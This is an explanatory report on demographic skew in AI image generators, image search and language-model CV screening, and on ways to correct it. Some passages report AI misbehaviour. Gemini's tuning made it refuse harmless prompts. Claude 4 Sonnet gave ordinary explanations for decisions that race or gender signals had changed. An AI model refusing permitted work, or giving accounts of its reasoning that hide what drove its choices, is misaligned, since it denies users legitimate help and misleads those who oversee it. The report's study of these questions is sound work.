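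| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Women hired 24 percentage points more often after a balanced page | Almost nothing | Same session |
| *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* | White men chosen 6 points more often | Some knowledge of the job, but only faces to choose from | Same session |
| Wilson and colleagues | Up to 90% of choices followed the AI's preference | CVs of similar quality | Same session |

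The studies measure outcomes too different to rank exactly, but the largest effects come from tasks that gave participants little other information to base a decision on. In real hiring, applicants also differ in experience, interviews and references, so a picture or a recommendation should matter less. But a recruiter who has a minute for each CV may be deciding under conditions closer to those in the laboratory.

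### Do small effects matter at scale?

Several of these researchers argue that even a small or temporary effect matters because so many people use AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives an estimate of 10 million users for Stable Diffusion, and Guilbeault and colleagues cite more than 400 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Vlasceanu and Amodio add that the effects could accumulate because people see many skewed results.

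The argument that small effects add up is fairly strong for hiring advice. If a tool changed one decision in a thousand, it would change 10,000 decisions in ten million applications, and somebody would lose an interview each time. The effect doesn't need to last, because the recruiter decides while looking at the advice. But the tools do need to mostly favour the same groups. Otherwise some of the losses cancel out in the totals, although individual applicants still lose interviews.

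The long-run effect of skewed image results depends largely on whether the effect of one page lasts until the viewer sees the next. Kay and colleagues' equation for a viewer's second guess gives the first guess a weight of 0.80 and women's share of the page a weight of 0.07. If the same equation applied after every page, the difference between seeing only women and seeing only men would grow from 7 percentage points and level off at 35 (0.07 / (1 − 0.80) = 0.35). If each effect faded before the next page, the difference would stay at 7 points. The 35 is only an illustration, because the 0.80 may partly reflect people's inconsistency when they guess twice, and no experiment has shown viewers such pages for months.

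Some evidence suggests that repetition strengthens a bias within one session. In another experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answers of an AI that leaned towards "sad". They answered "sad" 51% of the time in the first round with the AI and 61% in the last. This didn't happen when they saw other people's answers. The experiment lasted only an hour, so it doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing over years.

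The argument also assumes that people often see skewed pictures of workers. Gleason and colleagues found that people seldom search for pictures of occupations, but search data alone would underestimate exposure because people also see generated pictures in advertisements, articles and presentations. The effect of these pictures depends on how they differ from the ones people would otherwise have seen. For example, an AI-generated picture of a male CEO doesn't add to the skew if it replaces a stock photo of a male CEO.

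The link between changed impressions and changed careers has been tested least. A woman who feels less welcome after seeing a page of pictures of men may still apply for the job, and Jobindex doesn't know which of the people its recruiters contacted were hired. A search engine or job site could test this link by showing a random group of users more balanced pictures for several months, then comparing the jobs they applied for with those other users applied for.

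## Can the skew be corrected, and what should replace it?

The skew can often be corrected, but the easiest methods are the least reliable. Asking a system to be fair may do nothing, or it may turn a set of pictures of men into a set of pictures of women. Editing a model's internal numbers or reordering search results has worked better in tests. People also disagree about what a corrected result should look like, so critics may object even when a method meets its target.

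### Repairing the training data

An image generator's skew depends heavily on its training data, as OpenAI found when it accidentally made one worse. Before training DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, OpenAI used software to filter out violent and sexual ones. To check the effect, it trained one copy of an earlier generator, GLIDE, on the full collection and another on the filtered version. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full collection drew more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered version drew almost only men, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*.

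The filter had removed more pictures of women than of men. It cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspects that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filtering software was also biased.

These cuts look too small to explain the result. If the collection had started with equal numbers of men and women, it would still have been about 48% women after the cuts. Perhaps the filter removed a larger share of the pictures of female CEOs than of women overall, or the generator amplified a small change.

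To repair the damage, OpenAI made some of the remaining pictures count more than others during training. It trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one, and used this formula:

weight = P(full collection) / P(filtered collection)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the full collection, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times as much as it would without weighting. Pictures that resemble the ones the filter removed therefore have more effect on training. With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the one trained on the full collection.

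However, that model also drew more men than women for "a ceo". The weights undo the filter's effect but leave the web's own skew in place, as OpenAI acknowledges. A developer could use similar weights to reach a different mix, such as half women, but would first have to choose a mix for every occupation.

Rewriting the captions is less tested. Girrbach and colleagues did it and Seshadri and colleagues suggested it, but neither group retrained a generator to see whether it would help.

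### Training that may overshoot

Developers can also correct a finished model by training it further on example answers and feedback. This seems to work, but it may overcorrect. Several language models favour women when they judge CVs, and OLMo 3 became more likely to choose women for its stories after its later training.

In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call such a result "overdebiasing". They gave ten language models 300 real CVs, each in three versions, marked "Gender: Male", marked "Gender: Female" or with no gender. The bias against men was strongest in health care, where women are 65% of workers worldwide. Either a stereotype or an overcorrection could explain this, and the researchers couldn't separate the two because they tested only finished models.

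Researchers tested whether giving the models more information about applicants would narrow the gap between men and women. An employer who knows little about an applicant may use gender to guess the rest, so a fuller CV should reduce that reliance on gender. But for eight of the ten models, the gap stayed about the same however much of the CV was provided, so asking applicants for longer CVs would probably not fix those models.

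### Hidden words in the prompt

In 2022 OpenAI corrected DALL-E 2 without retraining it. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that applied whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving a race or gender. Afterwards, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

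OpenAI also didn't say how the technique worked, but users found out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and it drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE". OpenAI was evidently adding words to the end of the prompt, and DALL-E 2 drew them on the signs. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population" (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022).

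This method takes little effort, and because it picks the words at random, a large set of pictures should come close to the chosen proportions. But *Stable Bias*, published a year later, found that DALL-E 2 still drew white men about 97% of the time for jobs such as "CEO". The audit may have used a version without the hidden words, or the words may have been added too rarely or had no effect on the pictures.

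Outsiders couldn't easily tell which. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told New Scientist at the time that this lack of transparency made it hard for the public to judge how good the models were. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" because it did not change the culture that had produced the data.

### Asking for diversity openly

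Users can add such words themselves. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested five image generators on five occupations, comparing a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", with one that explicitly asked for diversity. In the table, the first figure is for the neutral prompt and the second is for the diversity prompt.

| Generator | Women among CEOs | White people among CEOs | Women among nurses |
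| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 3 | 70% → 100% | 10% → 40% | 30% → 29% |
| Google's Imagen 4 | 50% → 90% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 100% → 60% | 100% → 100% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| xAI's Grok-2 | 0% → 100% | 90% → 30% | 100% → 100% |

(The shares of white people leave out anyone who didn't look Asian, Black or white.)

Grok-2 went from drawing no female CEOs to drawing only female CEOs, and did the same for software engineers. Only FLUX.1-dev drew fewer women as CEOs than before. Each figure comes from ten pictures, so the exact percentages mean little. A generator that draws women 75% of the time would draw women in all ten pictures in about one test in 18. But a change from no women to ten is too large to be chance.

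Three of the generators drew only women as nurses, both before and after the request for diversity. They seem to treat "diverse" as meaning women and people who aren't white, so the request doesn't add men to a job they already draw as female.

A generator also usually makes each picture separately, without access to the other nine. A picture of one person can't be diverse by itself, so if the generator responds to the request with the same kind of person each time, the set will be as uniform as before.

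Wan and Chang tried to solve this with FairCritic, a method that uses a second model to look at several pictures together. DALL-E 3 draws a set of pictures, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images judges whether the set is biased, and any advice it gives goes into the next prompt. To save money, the researchers allowed only one round of advice.

Researchers tested FairCritic on pictures of two people with contrasting jobs, such as a CEO and an assistant. Without correction, 74% of the people fitted the gender stereotype for their job. With FairCritic, 51% did, close to the researchers' target of 50%. For pairs with different ranks in the same field, the share fell from 59% to 53%.

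A plain instruction worked less well. For those same pairs of different rank, telling DALL-E 3 that anyone could hold either job "irrespective of their gender" reduced the share to 44%, so the pictures leaned slightly against the stereotype. For the ten most stereotyped occupations, the share fell from 96% to 63%, a large improvement but still a clear skew.

FairCritic's averages could hide opposite skews in individual occupations. The method also needs several pictures before it can give advice, which makes it slow and expensive for somebody who wants just one. Wan and Chang tested it only on DALL-E 3, so it may not work as well with generators that follow instructions less closely.

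### Telling a hiring model to ignore race and gender

An employer can add a similar instruction when using a language model to screen CVs. Earlier studies found that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed those results, then made the task more realistic.

The researchers tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In the simple version of the test, these kept racial gaps in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, even though the instructions hadn't changed. For Mistral Small,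 an open model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

Small changes to the task removed the gap and brought it back. The three commercial models showed no measurable gap when they had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

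The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause. It also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. The study therefore shows that realistic details can stop an instruction from working, but not why.

An employer wouldn't have discovered the problem by reading the models' explanations. In one test, changing the race or gender signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but its explanations gave only ordinary reasons and never mentioned race or gender.

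The 2026 PNAS study of AI-written CVs also found that instructions correct the skew poorly. Carlos Carrasco Farré told SMC España that asking the models to be neutral did almost nothing, while asking them to favour women overshot by more than 20% of the score. The gap in the most segregated occupations was about 2.7%, so the correction was at least seven times as large as the gap. In his experience, many companies rely on such instructions.

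Hiding the applicant's gender, when possible, is more dependable. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose men and women equally often once neutral labels replaced their names. But a real CV contains other clues. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to CVs without names. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are white. An employer could delete the college too, but it may be relevant to the job.

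### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks's alternative was to change the model's internal numbers while it reads a CV. They started with a separate set of short invented scenarios and recorded the model's numbers for Black and white people, and for men and women. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, much as subtracting "man" from "woman" does for word embeddings. Each applicant has a position along that direction, and the edit moves everyone to the midpoint between the two groups:

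v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the model's list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the applicant's position along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose Black applicants average 6 on this scale and white applicants average 2, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an applicant at 6 to 4 along that direction and changes nothing else. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

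In the realistic tests where instructions had failed, the edit usually reduced the gap to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had built it from scenarios that didn't involve colleges. This is good evidence that the models had been responding to race, not just to the colleges' prestige or location.

The edit somewhat damaged the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 lost 0.5, but the smaller of two Gemma-3 models fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. A cruder version that set each position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from any value they normally produce.

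An employer who uses a commercial chatbot can't make this edit, because the company that runs the model controls its internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks could test it only on open models, and they compared only Black with white applicants and men with women. They measured success by whether a model treats the same CV alike whoever sent it, which doesn't show whether the model picks good candidates.

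Developers can also adjust how an image generator works internally, but when Kim and colleagues changed the guidance step, most of the skew remained.

### Reordering search results

A search engine can correct skewed results just by moving some pictures up the page. Feng and Shah tested three ways to do this. The simplest gives every picture the same chance of swapping places with a random picture further down.

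Their second method, relevance-aware swapping, protects the pictures at the top, since those usually fit the query best. It gives the picture in position *i* of a list of *n* pictures this relevance weight:

W = (1 − i/n) / log₂(i + 1)

The picture's chance of being swapped is ρ × (1 − W), where ρ sets how much shuffling to allow. The third method, fairness-greedy, doesn't use chance. It keeps the first picture, then repeatedly compares the share of women so far with a target and moves up the next picture of whichever gender is underrepresented.

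Suppose a search for "CEO" returns seven men followed by three women, the target is 30% women, and ρ is 0.6:

| Position | Original | Relevance weight | Chance of a swap | Fairness-greedy result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Man | 0.90 | 6% | Man |
| 2 | Man | 0.50 | 30% | Woman |
| 3 | Man | 0.35 | 39% | Man |
| 4 | Man | 0.26 | 44% | Man |
| 5 | Man | 0.19 | 48% | Woman |
| 6 | Man | 0.14 | 51% | Man |
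| 7 | Man | 0.10 | 54% | Man |
| 8 | Woman | 0.06 | 56% | Woman |
| 9 | Woman | 0.03 | 58% | Man |
| 10 | Woman | 0 | None below it | Man |

Relevance-aware swapping mostly changes the bottom of the page, where changes matter least. The first picture has a 6% chance of moving, and only three of the nine pictures that could replace it show women. The chance that a woman ends up first is therefore 2%, and the chance that one ends up second is about 11%. The top three pictures would still all show men about 73% of the time.

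After the first picture, the list is 100% men and women are underrepresented, so Fairness-greedy moves the first woman up from position 8 to position 2. The list is then half women, so the next two places go to men. The same rule puts the other two women in positions 5 and 8.

The results for "CEO United States", the query that had returned almost only men on Google, fit this example. On Feng and Shah's score, where zero is a perfect match with the workforce, relevance-aware swapping lowered the score only from 0.172 to 0.160. Fairness-greedy lowered it to 0.021, better than an evenly mixed list would score. Random swaps also made some good results worse, raising the score for engineers from 0.040 to 0.052.

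Fairness-greedy requires data on the real share of women in each job and the apparent gender of everyone pictured, and software often gets people's apparent gender wrong. It also can't promote pictures that aren't in the results. Feng and Shah measured how much the skew fell, but not whether users liked the new pages. Kay and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to pages that matched the stereotype.

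Meta's system for balancing housing and job advertisements is a similar correction on a real platform, though it changes bids instead of positions.

### Gemini's historical pictures

The best-known failed correction is Google's. In February 2024 it gave its chatbot, Gemini, the ability to draw people. Users soon posted historically implausible results, including racially diverse groups drawn in response to requests for Nazi-era German soldiers, and pictures of the US Founding Fathers that included people who weren't white (MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles*, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from drawing people three weeks after the launch and published an explanation the next day (Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*).

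Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to avoid known problems with such tools. Because Gemini's users come from all over the world, he wrote, someone who asks for football players may want "a range of people".

The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model became so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. Together these problems produced pictures that Raghavan called "embarrassing and wrong". He also wrote that Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. He didn't specify in the explanation whether the tuning changed the model itself or added words to prompts.

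The case shows that a correction rule has to distinguish prompts that have a historically accurate answer, such as German soldiers in 1943, from prompts that don't, such as "a football player". A rule that treats both the same way will produce nonsense for one of them, however well it works for the other. The case doesn't show that correction was a mistake in the first place, although some people treat it as proof.

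Google doesn't seem to have made a wide range of people its default since then. In early 2026, Roberto Balestri tested a later Google generator, which drew mostly white women for prompts such as "a human being".

### Four possible targets

A developer who can control the skew still has to decide where to set it. For pictures, there are at least four options.

One option is to make results **match the workforce**, as Feng and Shah did using official job statistics. The argument for this is that people learn from pictures. Kay and colleagues found that viewers' guesses about who does a job moved slightly towards what they had seen, so accurate results should make those guesses more accurate, or at least no less so. This target also means a search company doesn't have to decide what society ought to look like.

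But matching real-world proportions passes on whatever inequality already exists. Vlasceanu and Amodio argue that search results can carry a society's inequality into new decisions. Their participants were less willing to hire a woman for an unfamiliar job after seeing a page of mostly men, and an accurate page can have this effect as easily as an inaccurate one. The correct proportions also differ by country, and prompts seldom name one. If a third of the CEOs shown were women, that would match the United States as a whole but far exceed the share at South Korea's largest companies.

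One possible target is **equal shares**. Wan and Chang say a fair generator would be equally likely to draw a man or a woman for any job. This standard is more convincing for generated pictures than for search results. A generated picture of a CEO has no real person to misrepresent, and there is no obvious reason for it to repeat past proportions.

But viewers may still treat the pictures as evidence. A page with equal numbers of male and female firefighters could suggest that half of firefighters are women, when the US figure is 8%. For race, the target also depends on how many groups are used. Black people would make up a third of the pictures with the three groups in Raza and colleagues' results, but a seventh with seven groups. They make up 12.7% of US workers.

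**A generator can vary the people across a set of results.** In Raghavan's example of the football players, the results only have to include more than one kind of person, in no particular proportion. This avoids the argument about baselines and allows for users living in many countries.

Variety is also so vague a goal that it is almost useless to an auditor, because a set of pictures with one woman and 99 men meets it just as a set with 50 of each does. Someone who asks for one picture can't see whether the results vary. Asking for variety can also fail in practice, since Raza and colleagues found that several generators responded with a different kind of uniformity.

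**One option is to follow the user's request and its context.** Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Few people would disagree, and this rule would have prevented the images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

It doesn't settle what a neutral prompt should return, though, because the user hasn't said what they want. Inferring this from clicks could bring the skew back, because Kay and colleagues found a preference for stereotypical photos. Leaving users to ask for what they want also makes more work for some of them, such as the Black participants in Gleason and colleagues' study who added "Black" to their searches.

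A generator could combine these targets by following the context where there is one and otherwise varying its results around a stated baseline, which is roughly what Google says it was trying to do. Developers would still have to choose the baseline, and they would have the harder job of getting the generator to recognise when the context should decide the result.

None of the four fits hiring very well. Most hiring experiments, including Karvonen and Marks's, use the standard that the same CV should get the same decision whatever the applicant's race or gender. The four-fifths rule instead compares the share of real applicants in each group who pass. A tool can meet the first standard and fail the four-fifths rule if the groups' CVs differ on average, so an employer may need to check both.

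### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has taken a position in this dispute through its purchasing rules. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that shouldn't distort a model's answers. One of its examples is a model that generated pictures of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings with their race or sex changed.

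Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Hidden words like those OpenAI added in 2022 would probably be hard to reconcile with that standard, but an openly described default might meet it. The order and Aitken's criticism lead to a similar demand here, although they arise from very different concerns.

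The order covers what agencies buy, not what companies offer the public. In December 2025 the White House's budget office issued guidance on how agencies should apply it, and they had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. New contracts for language models must require compliance with the two principles, and sellers must provide documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The guidance doesn't set a share of men, women or any ethnic group that a model should show. The order defines the models it covers as those that write answers in ordinary language, so a separate image generator seems to fall outside it.

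The opposing view is that an uncorrected model isn't neutral either. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a system is biased if it unfairly passes on a bias from society, even when its designers didn't intend it to. Before anybody types a prompt, the developer has also chosen which websites to collect from, which pictures to filter out and how strongly the generator should follow the prompt. Any of these choices can change who appears, so a company that leaves the result alone is still choosing to accept it.

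Supporters of the order could reply that only a deliberate attempt to change who appears, not a side effect, puts the developer's politics into the product. OpenAI's filter shows why that distinction is hard to make. It unintentionally removed female CEOs, and OpenAI had to intervene deliberately to bring them back. A rule based only on intent would have allowed the filter but might not have allowed the repair.
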